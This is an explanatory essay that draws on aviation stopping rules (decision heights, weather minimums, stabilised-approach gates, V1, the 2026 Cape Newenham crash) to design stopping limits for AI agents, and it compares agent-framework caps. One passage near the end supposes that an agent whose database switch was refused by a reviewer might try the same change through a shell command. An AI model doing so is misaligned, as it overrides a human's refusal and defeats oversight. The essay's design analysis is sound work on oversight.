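# Decision Heights and Weather Minimums as Templates for Agent Stopping Rules

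## How pilots' decision heights and weather minimums work

A decision height is a published height at which a pilot descending towards a runway on instruments must climb away unless they have the required view of the runway. Weather minimums are the lowest visibility in which a pilot may fly a given approach and the lowest height to which they may descend without that view. Regulators and procedure designers set both before the flight, when they have time to think.

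An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls, counts its steps and can end the run. Agents pose a similar design problem, because somebody has to decide before the run when the agent must stop, hand over to a human or abandon the task. People in aviation have written such stopping rules, and rewritten them after accidents, for decades.

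### Two approaches at Cape Newenham

On 20 August 2026 a Cessna 441, a twin-engine turboprop, crashed near the airstrip at Cape Newenham in southwest Alaska, killing both pilots and all six passengers. The US Army Corps of Engineers had chartered the flight from Anchorage (Erickson and Naiden, 2026, *NTSB says Security Aviation plane was on its 2nd landing attempt*). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, had released its preliminary report by 16 September (Naiden, 2026, *Preliminary report highlights worsening visibility before Cape Newenham crash that killed 8*).

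According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), the chart for the approach gave minimums of 1,320 feet above sea level and 3 miles of visibility. It also cautioned that the runway lies on the slope of a 2,306-foot mountain, with high terrain on both sides and at the south end. A second caution read, "Successful go-around improbable if initiated past the MAP." A go-around means abandoning the landing and climbing away, and the MAP is the missed approach point, here 2.2 miles short of the runway.

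When the aircraft left Anchorage, the latest report from Cape Newenham gave 10 miles of visibility. A controller cleared the crew for the approach at 10:27, but they chose to wait in a holding pattern. At 10:43 the automated weather station at the strip reported a quarter mile of visibility, with patches of fog. At 11:02 it reported 3 miles, exactly the minimum, and the crew asked for the approach.

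Tracking data showed the aircraft at about 1,025 feet before it reached the start of the final descent, and at about 425 feet when contact was lost, 2.3 miles before the missed approach point. That is almost 900 feet below the published figure. At 11:14 the crew reported a missed approach, said they were in visual conditions and cancelled their instrument clearance. They told a technician on the ground that they would try Platinum, an airport 23 miles to the north, then radioed back that they had been unable to contact it.

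At 11:24 they told the controller that the weather at Cape Newenham had improved and asked for a second approach. By the time the controller cleared them for it, the weather station was again reporting a quarter mile of visibility in fog, with an overcast at 300 feet. This time the aircraft started its final descent much higher, at about 2,400 feet. It crossed the missed approach point at about 1,000 feet and kept descending. The data end with the aircraft at about 600 feet, 1.3 miles from the runway.

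The report is preliminary and does not identify a cause. The altitudes show where the aircraft was, but not what the pilots could see or why they kept going.

### What happens on an instrument approach

An instrument approach is a set route that a pilot can fly without seeing the ground. It runs through fixes, which are named points in the sky. At Cape Newenham the crew joined at an initial approach fix, turned towards the runway near an intermediate fix, and came to the final approach fix, where the last descent may begin. From there they could descend to 1,320 feet, and lower only if they had the required view of the runway. A pilot who reaches the missed approach point, where the approach ends, without that view must fly the missed approach, a published route that climbs away to a safe place to hold or leave.

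An instrument approach procedure includes a route to follow if the pilot abandons the landing, called the missed approach. Under the federal definition in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the procedure ends either at a point from which the pilot can complete a landing or at a position where the ordinary obstacle clearance for holding or cruising applies. According to *Section 4. Arrival Procedures*, part of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) manual for pilots, clearance for an approach includes clearance for its published missed approach unless the controller instructs otherwise. A pilot who abandons the landing therefore normally already has a route and permission to fly it.

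The visibility figure is consistent with the runway's distance from the missed approach point, which is 2.2 miles. A pilot at that point with 3 miles of visibility can expect to see the runway. With a quarter of a mile, the pilot would have to fly almost two miles farther, through the stretch the chart warns about, before seeing it.

A runway can have more than one set of minimums. The FAA publishes different minimums for different categories of aircraft, and sometimes a second set for pilots who cannot identify a particular fix. If the procedure, the pilot's authorisation and the equipment on board imply different heights, the highest one applies.

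### Three conditions and a default

The central rule is in the eCFR's *§ 91.175 Takeoff and landing under IFR* (IFR stands for instrument flight rules; lawyers cite the passage as 14 CFR 91.175(c)). No pilot may go below the minimum descent altitude, or continue an approach below the decision altitude, unless all of these hold:

1. The aircraft is continuously in a position to land on the intended runway at a normal rate of descent, using normal manoeuvres. On airline and charter flights, that descent must also bring the wheels down within the touchdown zone.
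2. The flight visibility, meaning how far ahead the pilot can see from the cockpit, is at least the published figure.
3. The pilot can distinctly see and identify at least one item from a list of ten, which includes the approach lights, the threshold and its markings, and the runway itself.

(US military aircraft are exempt, and there are separate provisions for enhanced-vision equipment and for the special approaches that trained crews fly in very low visibility.)

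A pilot may continue the landing only while all three conditions hold, and needs no particular reason to abandon it. If fog makes it hard to tell whether the lights ahead belong to the runway, the third condition fails and the pilot must start the missed approach immediately. Under the opposite rule, "continue unless you see a problem", the same doubt would lead the pilot to carry on and land. The conditions apply until touchdown, so a pilot who has the runway in sight at the minimum and then loses it in a fog bank must also climb away.

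The closed list of ten items replaced vaguer wording that accepted approach lights, the threshold, or "other markings identifiable with the approach end of the runway". The FAA's *Takeoff and Landing Minimums* (1981) explained that some pilots had read that last phrase to include towers, smoke stacks and buildings, some of them far from the runway, and may have been descending because they could see them. Some were using strings of landmarks to improvise their own approaches. The 1981 rule prohibited this by naming the acceptable references and excluding everything else. The FAA also specified that a general glow of approach lights through fog does not count.

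Several people who commented on the draft wanted to drop the visibility condition. They argued that pilots have no instrument for measuring flight visibility and that the list would be enough on its own. The FAA conceded that a pilot's estimate is inexact but kept the condition, because a pilot can see one listed light distinctly and still see too little to control the descent. It also declined to rely on ground reports alone, because they have errors of their own and would force pilots to abandon some safe landings.

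### One decision, or a floor

The limit itself comes in two kinds, and they work differently.

On approaches with vertical guidance, the pilot follows a sloping path down to a decision altitude and decides there whether to land or climb, without levelling off for a longer look. A decision height is the same thing measured from the ground instead of sea level. Approaches without vertical guidance, like the one at Cape Newenham, have a minimum descent altitude instead. The pilot may descend to it, fly level and keep looking for the runway until the missed approach point, but may not go below it without the required view.

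The limits differ in how far an aircraft may sink below them. A descending aircraft's momentum keeps it sinking for a moment after the pilot starts the climb. In *Decision time*, Williams describes a practice approach with a decision altitude of 216 feet on which he started the missed approach slightly above that height and still sank to about 180. That was legal because the procedure's designers allow for the dip. Williams could find no definitive FAA figure for its size. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation body, lists margins of 130 and 143 feet for the two slowest categories of aircraft when they use an ordinary pressure altimeter, and airliner pilots told him that 50 feet is typical for a go-around begun at 200.

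A minimum descent altitude has no such allowance. The pilot must start levelling off early enough to stay at or above it, so the test standard for an instrument rating allows a deviation of up to 100 feet above that altitude and none below. A minimum descent altitude therefore limits how low the aircraft may fly, whereas a decision altitude only sets the point by which the pilot must begin to act.

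### Where the number comes from

A minimum mostly marks the height below which abandoning the approach, rather than landing, gets too difficult.

When the FAA protects a missed approach from obstacles, it assumes that the pilot starts the climb at the decision altitude, or at the missed approach point and no lower than the minimum descent altitude. It also assumes that the aircraft then climbs at least 200 feet per nautical mile, unless the chart calls for more. A climb of 200 feet per nautical mile equals 400 feet per minute at a ground speed of 120 knots and 600 feet per minute at 180 knots.

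A simplified calculation shows how this fixes the limit. Suppose an obstacle of height *H* stands *d* nautical miles beyond the decision point. An aircraft that loses *L* feet in changing from descent to climb, and then climbs at the standard gradient, passes over the obstacle at the decision altitude minus *L* plus 200*d*. If it has to clear the obstacle by a margin *m*, then

decision altitude ≥ *H* + *m* + *L* − 200*d*

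If a 900-foot ridge is three nautical miles away, an aircraft climbing 200 feet per nautical mile gains 600 feet before reaching it. With a margin of 100 feet and a height loss of 50, the lowest possible decision altitude is 900 + 100 + 50 − 600 = 450 feet. If the ridge were one mile closer, the lowest possible decision altitude would be 650 feet. Better runway lights or a more skilful pilot would not change that figure.

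Real designers follow a long rulebook, the FAA's *United States Standard for Terminal Instrument Procedures (TERPS)* (2024). They must also keep the descending aircraft clear of terrain, which can push the minimum even higher. The minimum is the lower edge of the airspace that has been checked. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) describes how designers define a volume of airspace around the route that they can prove is clear of terrain and that other routes may not cross.

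Outside that volume, the published missed approach may no longer work. The Aeronautical Charting Forum's *Using an ODP in lieu of the Published Missed Approach Procedure* (2007) records an argument between FAA staff and industry over what a pilot should do in that position. (An ODP is a published departure route that avoids obstacles.) An FAA specialist held that the published missed approach is no longer any good once a pilot has left the minimum descent altitude or passed the missed approach point. Another participant warned that trying to follow it from there could be fatal at many airports in rugged country. After two rounds of draft wording, they still had not agreed on what to recommend instead.

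At Cape Newenham, an aircraft climbing at the standard gradient from 1,320 feet needs almost five nautical miles to reach the height of the 2,306-foot summit. From 600 feet, it needs eight and a half. A turboprop can climb more steeply, but nobody had designed or checked a route for it to follow from there.

### Other limits fixed in advance

Some limits apply well before the aircraft reaches its minimum altitude. Charter flights like the one to Cape Newenham come under the eCFR's *§ 135.225 IFR*, which bars a pilot from beginning an instrument approach, or its final segment, unless the latest weather report is at or above the minimums. If a worse report arrives after the aircraft has passed the final approach fix, the pilot may descend to the minimum altitude and judge the actual conditions there. Reported visibility was 3 miles before the first approach, which just met the minimum, and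 a quarter of a mile before the second, which was far below it. The rule has exceptions, including one for enhanced-vision equipment, so the low report alone does not establish a violation.

The first approach also shows why pilots need to see for themselves at the bottom, even when a good weather report has let them start. The weather station was reporting 3 miles of visibility when the crew asked to begin, but the technician told the NTSB that during that approach, fog was hiding a reference point only 1⅞ miles from the weather building.

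Pilots of private flights face no such bar and may descend to the minimum for a look, whatever the reported weather. The FAA proposed ending this "look-see" privilege in 1972 and withdrew the proposal in 1975 after objections.

Airlines have a similar restriction. Before 1981, an airline pilot on an approach without vertical guidance could continue after a bad weather report only if the aircraft had already reached the minimum descent altitude. The FAA came to believe that this led some crews to descend steeply close to the ground as soon as they passed the final approach fix, so that they would reach that altitude before the next report. The 1981 rule let pilots continue if they had already passed the fix when the report arrived, which removed the reason to hurry.

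Stabilised-approach gates are heights by which an aircraft must be on the right path, at the right speed and set up for landing. Airlines commonly set them at 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. If the approach isn't stabilised by then, the crew is supposed to go around, but pilots often continue anyway.

Fuel also has a minimum. Under ICAO standards, a jet's final reserve is enough fuel to hold for 30 minutes at 1,500 feet above the airport. The crew must plan to land with this reserve unused, and must declare an emergency if they calculate that they will land with less.

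Two limits reverse the default. One is V1, a speed the crew work out before each takeoff. The eCFR's *§ 1.2 Abbreviations and symbols* defines it as both the highest speed at which the pilot can take the first action to stop and still stop within the available distance, and the lowest speed at which the aircraft can lose an engine and still take off safely. The crew brake if a serious failure happens below V1, but continue the takeoff if it happens above V1, because there is no longer enough runway to stop. V1 is a commit point, a point after which stopping is impossible or more dangerous than continuing.

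Alert height works similarly in automatic landings with duplicated equipment. If part of that equipment fails above the alert height, the crew go around. If it fails below, they normally continue the landing, since the remaining equipment can complete it. The missed approach point at Cape Newenham is also close to being a commit point, though there the reason is the mountain.

Personal minimums are limits that pilots set for themselves, allowing for recent practice, fatigue and the aircraft they are flying. They may be stricter than the legal minimums but never looser. In Business Aviation Insider's *Personal Minimums*, Daniel Galvin, senior captain and safety and standards captain at the business-aviation operator MP Air, advises adding at least 100 feet and a quarter of a mile to the published minimums when anything about the flight is unfamiliar. He also says that two pilots should agree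 on their numbers before they board, and that passengers should have no influence on them. By law, a charter captain with under 100 hours in command of a given type of turbine aeroplane must generally add 100 feet and half a mile to the published minimums.

### The five parts

All these limits have the same five parts: a place, a condition, a default, a prepared action, and someone with authority over exceptions.

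The place can be a location, a height, a speed or an amount of fuel, so long as the crew can tell when they have reached it. The condition is whatever must be true there for the flight to go on as planned. The default is what happens if the condition fails or nobody can tell whether it holds. It is usually to abandon the plan, though past V1 it is to continue the takeoff. The prepared action is what the crew then do. It is worked out beforehand and may be a published climb, a braking procedure or an emergency call.

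Aviation allows quite a few exceptions to its rules, but it is easy to overlook who has the authority to make them. In 1981 the FAA kept its power to approve non-standard approaches because some airports need them. At many Alaskan airfields, and at Palm Springs and Missoula, the pilot has to fly visually from the missed approach point to the airport, and may start with none of the listed references in view. Specialists approve these procedures on the ground, after a study shows that they are as safe as standard ones. In the air, a captain may break the rules as far as an emergency requires. Without an emergency, a pilot who reaches the minimum and badly wants to land has no authority to lower it.

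## How well limits set in advance hold with people

A minimum takes the decision away from the pilot at a point when the pilot has a few seconds, other work to do, and passengers who want to arrive. The people who set the number, perhaps years earlier in an office, had time to work out the climb and the obstacles, and they gave up nothing by requiring the pilot to climb away. The arrangement can still look odd, because they knew less about the case than the pilot, who is the only person who can see the particular fog and runway.

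The pilot has also just spent an hour or more trying to get to this runway. Psychologists call it escalation of commitment when people put more into a failing course of action because of what they have already put in. If pilots are prone to it, their judgment is at its worst when they need it. A limit set before the flight avoids this problem if they keep to it, but they often don't.

### Experiments on deciding beforehand

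In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) ran controlled experiments in which senior executives had to decide whether to stop a failing new product. The executives showed a strong bias towards carrying on, and the researchers tested five aids meant to reduce it. Better information made little difference, as did having the executives commit at launch to a decision rule of their own. The two most effective aids were committing them to a predetermined rule and bringing in a new decision maker for the decision to stop or continue, with the new decision maker doing marginally better. No aid removed the bias completely.

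Executives in both precommitment conditions committed early, so timing can't explain why one kind of rule worked better than the other. Perhaps people who write their own rule make it lenient, or feel free to revise it later. Either would count against personal minimums and, if a result about executives applies to software at all, against having an agent draft its own stopping rule at the start of a run.

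*Deescalation strategies*, Simonson and Staw's 1992 comparison of remedies for escalation, included minimum targets, where people name in advance the result that would make them change course. The replication atlas kept by FORRT, a research-reproducibility group, lists one attempt to repeat this study, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, as a failure. They followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could, did not find the original effects, and then ran a second experiment with a stronger manipulation. But they were testing accountability, meaning whether people escalate less when they must answer for how they decided rather than for how things turned out. Their failure to replicate has little bearing on minimum targets, though it is a reason not to rely heavily on any one experiment of this kind.

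### What crews do at the stability gate

Airlines have been testing limits set in advance on a much larger scale for decades. The company chooses the height of a stabilised-approach gate, lists the conditions an approach must meet there, and makes a go-around the default if it doesn't meet them. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report to the Flight Safety Foundation, reports that 3.5 to 4% of approaches are unstable. Crews land from 95 to 97% of those. At the upper end of both ranges, 400 of every 10,000 approaches are unstable, and about 12 of those end in a go-around.

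These figures concern the companies' own stability gates, not the legal minimums. A crew that is 25 knots too fast at 500 feet in clear weather and lands anyway has broken company policy without going below any published minimum. The 3% figure therefore doesn't show how often pilots respect a decision altitude. The aircraft at Cape Newenham was well below its published minimum altitude on the first approach, but one accident doesn't show how often this happens.

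The 3% figure also combines approaches that differ a great deal. Most company policies require a go-around when even one parameter is out of limits, so a crew that is slightly fast counts the same as a crew that is fast, high and without landing flaps. Many flight-data monitoring programmes are looser and report an approach only if it exceeds more than one limit, and the FAA's data-sharing programme calls an approach unstable only if it exceeds more than two. Blajev and Curtis did not sort the approaches by how dangerous they were. Many of the 97% were presumably harmless, but they also include the worst ones.

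The 3% figure is also old. Blajev and Curtis took it largely from work published by 2011, and AIN's *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (August 2026) still gave 3 to 5% and described the problem as decades old. Organisations that track their own compliance told the Flight Safety Foundation project, off the record, that their rates had been in that range for a long time. A couple of airlines, however, put their rates close to 100%. If those reports were right, crews can keep to a gate of this kind, so the usual 3% can't be explained by the rule being impossible to follow.

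An earlier Flight Safety Foundation task force examined 76 approach-and-landing accidents and serious incidents from 1984 to 1997 and found that crews had started a go-around in only 17% of them. It identified "press-on-itis", continuing when conditions suggest otherwise, in 42%. Blajev and Curtis estimate that going around could prevent about 54% of all accidents. They multiply the 65% of accidents that happen during approach and landing by the 83% that a go-around would have avoided. This works only if the 83% applies to all approach-and-landing accidents. In their summary it refers to runway excursions (aircraft running off the runway), which are a smaller group, though elsewhere they apply a similar figure to all approach-and-landing accidents. The estimate also rests on judgments made in hindsight about flights that had already gone wrong, so it is rough at best.

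### Asking 2,340 pilots

The Foundation commissioned an online survey from the Presage Group, a consultancy, to find out why crews continue unstable approaches. The 2,340 pilots who completed it had a median of 10,000 flight hours, and two-thirds were captains. Each described one unstable approach, including what they noticed, felt and discussed in the minutes before they decided whether to continue.

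In the past five years, 27% of the pilots had only gone around, 21% had only landed from an unstable approach, and 52% had done both. Comparing the first two groups would mix the effects of the decision with differences between the pilots who made it. The researchers therefore focused on the pilots who had done both, and randomly assigned each of them to recall either their last go-around or the last unstable approach they continued to landing. The table gives some of their answers, scored from 1 to 6.

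| | Recalled a go-around | Recalled continuing | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the instability as risky or unmanageable | 4.20 | 2.36 | Yes |
| Had a gut feeling for threats | 4.30 | 3.29 | Yes |
| Anticipated a go-around | 4.11 | 3.29 | Yes |
| Knew the aircraft's limits | 4.72 | 4.77 | No |
| Felt confident of flying a go-around | 5.29 | 5.34 | No |
| Agreed with company policy | 4.29 | 4.24 | No |
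| Said the company reprimands pilots for unstable approaches | 50% | 45% | No |
| Approach was in visual conditions | 73% | 85% | Yes |
| Felt afterwards that the decision was right | 5.74 | 3.51 | Yes |

The pilots who continued the approach knew the limits and felt able to fly a go-around. They differed most from the pilots who went around in that the approach hadn't seemed dangerous to them. Neither fatigue nor company pressure to land made a significant difference. Peer pressure had slightly more influence on those who continued, though both groups rated it low.

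The largest social difference was in whether anyone spoke up. Go-around pilots were about four times as likely as unstable-approach pilots to recall somebody prompting the crew to go around (56% against 13%). Blajev and Curtis give these percentages for the two groups in general, so the figures may include the pilots who were not randomised. A prompt may cause a go-around, but a colleague is also more likely to speak up when the approach looks bad, and a really bad approach might have ended in a go-around anyway.

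Random assignment determined which type of event a pilot recalled, but the two types differed in ways that affect the whole comparison. The approaches that ended in go-arounds more often involved wind shear (20% against 13%), a contaminated runway (12% against 6%) and poor visual references (19% against 10%), so some of the gap in perceived danger may reflect a gap in actual danger. The randomised groups were also very unequal in size, at 16% and 36% of the sample, which could mean that assignment was uneven or that more pilots dropped out of one group.

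Memory may also have distorted the pilots' accounts. The events were on average a little over three years old, and every pilot knew how theirs had ended. Most of those who had continued remembered a normal landing, which makes it easy to remember the approach as manageable. Flight recorder data could have been used to check the reported speeds and heights, but the survey was anonymous and relied on the pilots' own reports. It is decent evidence of how pilots explain their decisions to themselves, but weaker evidence of what caused those decisions.

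Incident reports do little to narrow down the causes. Ross and Tomko (2021), in *Go-Around Noncompliance During Unstabilized Approaches and Landings in Commercial Aviation*, took a random sample of 95 US airline reports of unstable approaches from 2012 to 2016. They tested whether nine human factors, such as fatigue, time pressure and workload, predicted which crews would land. None was a significant predictor. Poor situational awareness came closest and was associated with nearly three times the odds of continuing, but the confidence interval ran from slightly below 1 to almost 9. With 95 reports, the study could easily have missed smaller effects. About 37% of these crews had gone around, roughly ten times the usual rate, so the crews who file reports are not typical.

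### Do pilots believe in the criteria?

Blajev and Curtis conclude that pilots find their companies' go-around criteria unrealistic. The scores for agreement with policy don't show this very clearly, because they are all above the middle of the scale and hardly differ in the randomised comparison.

A second experiment in the same survey provides better evidence. The researchers gave pilots a hypothetical flight and randomly varied the wind, braking conditions and runway length. They asked how large a deviation would make the pilot call for a go-around at different heights, by the pilot's own standards rather than company policy. On the whole, pilots thought they should be on the right path by about 800 feet, but that they could still correct excess speed or a high rate of descent at about 500. A single gate at 1,000 feet for everything comes earlier than many pilots think necessary. Poor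 braking conditions had a particularly large effect on when they would go around, but a standard gate does not vary with the runway surface.

A pilot at the gate may well think that the rule is wrong about this approach, and the company may do little to a pilot who acts on that. Fewer than half of those who recalled continuing thought that their company reprimands pilots for it. As the table shows, the go-around pilots had much the same expectation, so fear of a reprimand doesn't explain who went around, though the lack of it may help explain why so few do. Pilots who had continued reported little criticism from their company afterwards (2.2 out of 6) and equally little support, so it seems that in most cases nobody said anything.

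On average, pilots who had continued their approach leaned towards agreeing that they should not have, while almost all of those who had gone around thought they had been right. But regret comes too late to change that approach, and Blajev and Curtis suspect that pilots carry their low opinion of the criteria into the next one.

One proposal for raising compliance is to let crews adjust a limit within conditions set by the company. For example, a rule might require the aircraft to touch down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. Before the descent, the crew might agree to allow ten seconds for a long, dry runway, or confirm seven for a short, wet one. The limit would still be set in advance, since the crew couldn't extend it on the way down. Whether this would raise compliance is a guess, and the executives in the product experiments, who got little benefit from rules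 of their own, are a reason for doubt. Any improvement would have to come mostly from the company's conditions on the change.

### What managers knew

If crews rarely hear about the gates they ignore, it may be because their managers don't know. The Presage Group also surveyed managers and analysed answers from 128 who either had a say in go-around policy or checked the quality of daily operations.

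Only 32% said they knew the industry's compliance rate, and those who gave a figure put it at 20% on average, while the actual rate was about 3%. For their own company, 45% said they knew, and the average estimate was 34%. Nearly all worked at companies that analyse flight data. When the researchers asked what those data showed, fewer than half gave a figure, and the average was 44%.

Blajev and Curtis regard most of these estimates as far too high. They are probably right, but they had no access to the companies' records, and at least a couple of airlines claim near-perfect compliance. The 14 managers who reported rates below 10% from their flight data were more worried than the rest, scoring 4.0 on a six-point index of perceived threat, compared with 3.1. The direction of cause is unclear here too, since worried managers may be more likely to look up the number. Managers who saw a high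 risk were also more likely to hold jobs in which they could recommend changes but not make them.

Only 164 of 880 visits to the survey site led to a completed survey. Blajev and Curtis expect that respondents were more engaged than average. If so, the actual situation is worse than the survey results suggest.

### The record since then

On 4 August 2026 the UK Civil Aviation Authority warned in *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026) that it had found an increase in the number of unstable approaches that crews continue to a landing, based on incident reports and operators' safety data. The notice gives no counts, so it is hard to tell how large the increase is, or how much of it comes from more flights or better reporting.

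The regulator also found, from 2024 and 2025 data, that an approach continued in an unstable condition is 80 to 100 times more likely to lead to an adverse event, presumably compared with a stable approach. The event is usually a hard landing, a landing too far down the runway, or a tail strike, rather than a runway excursion. Going around wouldn't necessarily remove all the extra risk, because the gusty wind that unsettles one approach can also spoil the landing on the next attempt.

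A pilot may barely notice even a hundredfold increase in risk. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one stable approach in 10,000 leads to an adverse event. An unstable approach that the crew continues would then lead to one about once in 100 to 125 times. A pilot who flies 200 approaches a year, 4% of them unstable, and always lands would have an adverse event about every 12 to 16 years. The hundred or so uneventful landings in between would seem to show that the limit is too strict. An airline with 500 such pilots would see 32 to 40 events a year, which gives it evidence for the limit that each pilot mostly lacks. The Civil Aviation Authority warns that crews and organisations can misread an uneventful landing as proof that the margin was acceptable.

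Full compliance would have a price as well. If crews went around from every unstable approach, go-arounds for this reason would rise from about 12 to 400 per 10,000 approaches. Crews report that about one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's performance limits. At that rate the additional go-arounds would produce nearly 40 such outcomes. Smith (2018), in *Go Around Decision-Making & Execution Project Update / Next Steps*, a presentation by the head of the Presage Group, describes the dilemma openly: the industry wants crews to follow the policy, and does not want a go-around for every unstable approach. A policy that its own supporters don't want crews to follow to the letter is in an awkward position. (NASA researchers have worked on which criteria deserve a go-around, which is a matter of setting the numbers.)

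Technology may help pilots decide when to go around. In *Human-machine collaboration in destabilised approaches*, Beller, Bjurling and colleagues (2025) tested a digital assistant in a flight simulator at the Technical University of Munich, as part of the European SafeTEAM project. The assistant predicts, before the aircraft reaches the gate, whether the approach is likely to become unstable, and shows a caution on the pilots' main flight display. Beller and colleagues conclude that the assistant can improve safety, especially by getting pilots to go around when they should. It was less successful at helping them correct an approach early enough to avoid a go-around, and did not fully achieve this on fast approaches. Airline pilots flew 24 simulated approaches in the trial, too few to show how crews would respond to such warnings after a year of use.

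### Is a single measured limit easier to keep?

One explanation for the poor record is that stability gates are a list of soft criteria, and that pilots would respect a single measured limit with a clear default, such as a decision altitude. This idea is appealing because it would make finding the right number the main task in writing stopping rules.

The idea that people keep to clear-cut limits better than to ones that require judgment doesn't fit these rules very well. Stability criteria are mostly measurable. A pilot can read the speed and rate of descent from instruments and check whether the landing gear is down, and the usual policy is to go around if any one criterion fails. A decision altitude is a single number, but the pilot there must also judge flight visibility, which no cockpit instrument measures. The stability gate is therefore the more clear-cut of the two limits, yet crews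 whose approach fails it continue anyway about 97% of the time.

The two limits also differ in other ways. The decision altitude is law, while the 500-foot limit is company policy. A pilot who reaches the decision altitude in cloud can't see a runway to land on, but a pilot who is too fast at 500 feet on a clear day can see the runway straight ahead and has probably landed from there before. Any of these differences might explain why pilots keep to decision altitudes more faithfully, if they do.

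Blajev and Curtis make a narrower and more plausible claim, that crews respond better when a call or alert prompts them at the limit. Under many procedures the second pilot calls out only if something is wrong, so silence can mean that all is well, that the pilot missed the problem, or that a junior pilot didn't want to challenge the captain. They recommend calls that the pilot must make on every approach, and automatic alerts where the airline can install them. That would fit the difference in prompting between the two groups of pilots, but their argument rests partly on experience with ground-proximity warnings, and pilots have a stronger reason to obey a warning that they are about to hit a hill than one that they are slightly fast.

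Smith describes a procedure in which the second pilot calls at 1,000 feet whether the aircraft is configured for landing, and at 500 feet whether it is stable. Both are targets. At 300 feet the aircraft must be stable, and the only permitted calls are "300, stable" and "300, go-around". The procedure separates what the crew should aim for from the point at which they have to stop, and it gives the default a set wording that someone has to say aloud.

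After one airline adopted the new procedure, more of its go-arounds took place at around 100 feet. Smith takes this as a sign that the procedure was working, because crews were making fewer unnecessary go-arounds higher up. It could also mean that crews were continuing approaches for longer before giving up. A before-and-after comparison at one airline can't distinguish between these explanations.

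Smith outlines a simulator trial that is better designed to test the calls. It divides 30 crews into four groups: one uses existing procedures, one makes the calls on every approach, one calls only when something is wrong, and one learns the every-approach calls from online material with less coaching. Each crew flies ten evaluated approaches, some stable and some not, and neither the crew nor the simulator operator knows in advance which kind is coming. The trial can't test whether one criterion works better than several, because it doesn't vary the number of criteria separately.

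To test whether the number of criteria affects compliance, an airline would have to assign some crews a stability gate with one measured criterion and others a gate with the usual list, keeping the height, calls and management follow-up the same. The researchers would measure compliance from flight recorders. They would also count unnecessary go-arounds and unsafe landings, because a gate could achieve high compliance just by rarely requiring a go-around. Comparing stability gates with legal minimums would require recorder data on how often the same crews continue below a decision altitude, matched with what they could see at the time. Recorders can supply the height, but someone would still have to establish what was visible from the cockpit.

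## Choosing an agent's limits and where each one applies

A flight crew can ignore a stability gate and land, but an agent cannot continue if its harness ends the run after sixty steps. Developers can set a step limit in one line of code. It takes more work to find limits that depend on whether the task is going well, and to decide where in the task each one should apply.

Suppose a company asks an agent to copy 40,000 customer records from an old database to a new one, then switch the live service to the new one. The agent has a budget of 60 steps and $30. Until the switch, the old database serves the customers, so anyone can stop the run and delete the copy. After the switch, new orders and changes of address go only into the new database, so going back means losing them or finding a way to copy them to the old one.

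### What current frameworks offer

An agent framework is a ready-made harness that developers adapt to their own task. Three widely used frameworks are Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK (software development kit), the OpenAI Agents SDK (described in OpenAI's *Running agents*), and LangGraph from the company LangChain. LangChain also publishes add-on limits under its own name. The table lists the main limits in the three companies' documentation.

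| Limit | Framework | What happens when a run reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | Claude Agent SDK | The run ends with an error result and no final answer |
| Turns | OpenAI Agents SDK | The SDK raises an error, or returns a substitute answer if the developer has written a handler |
| Rounds of work ("super-steps") | LangGraph | The framework raises an error |
| Model calls | LangChain | The run ends, with or without an error |
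| Tool calls | LangChain | By default, further calls fail but the model carries on |
| Money | Claude Agent SDK | The run ends with an error result, after the response that reached the cap |
| Time for one tool call | OpenAI Agents SDK | The SDK can raise an error |
| Time for one attempt | LangGraph | The attempt fails, and the framework may retry it |
| Retries of a failed tool | LangChain | After three attempts by default, the model gets an error message and carries on |
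| Approval by a person | All three | The run waits, and if the person refuses, the model gets a message |

Several of these limits are off by default. Anthropic sets no default cap on turns or money, though it recommends a budget for agents in production. LangChain's caps on model calls are also off by default. LangGraph does have a default limit, which LangChain's JavaScript documentation gives as 25 super-steps. When a graph reaches the limit, LangChain suggests looking for an endless loop or, if the graph is simply complex, passing in a higher limit (its example is 1,000).

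A cap's effect also depends on the unit it counts. In the Claude Agent SDK, a turn is one model response together with all the tool calls it contains, so a single turn can include several actions. The final answer also takes a turn, so an agent capped at 60 turns can use tools on 59 and report on the last. If it calls a tool on the sixtieth, the run ends without a report. In the database task, a step means one such turn.

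A money cap does not limit spending exactly. The SDK can calculate a response's cost only after the response arrives, so spending can exceed the cap by the price of one response, plus whatever any subagents (helper agents started by the main one) spend before they stop. The SDK estimates these amounts from a built-in price list, and Anthropic warns developers not to bill customers based on them. The cap also covers only the current call. If the database run stops at $30 and somebody resumes it with the same setting, it can spend another $30.

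Some limits don't stop the run. When an agent exceeds LangChain's cap on tool calls, LangChain by default blocks the extra calls and lets the model decide when to finish. A refused approval has a similar effect. According to Anthropic, Claude typically responds to a refusal by trying a different approach or reporting that it could not proceed. So if a reviewer refuses the switch in the database task, the agent is still running and might try to make the same change with a shell command. A developer who wants a refusal to end the run has to program that separately.

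Retries can extend a task past its timeout. LangChain's *TimeoutPolicy* restarts the clock for each attempt, so a ten-minute limit with three attempts allows half an hour, plus any wait between attempts. When an attempt times out, LangGraph discards the results it was holding for that attempt, but it can't remove records the attempt has already written to an outside database, and a retry may write them again.

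The developer-site version of OpenAI's *Running agents* distinguishes failures, such as reaching the turn limit, from expected pauses, such as waiting for approval, after which the run should resume from the same state. This distinction is useful to a designer because a step limit that is reached in normal use is probably substituting for a gate that nobody has written.

### Fuel, minimums, alert height and V1

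Caps on turns, money, time and retries work like a fuel supply. They limit how much a run can lose, but they don't show whether it is making progress. A pilot with hours of fuel left can still be 900 feet below the minimum altitude. Framework caps also lack the reserve that flight crews must plan to have left when they land. The agent can use its entire budget, so a designer who wants to keep ten steps for cleanup has to build in that reserve.

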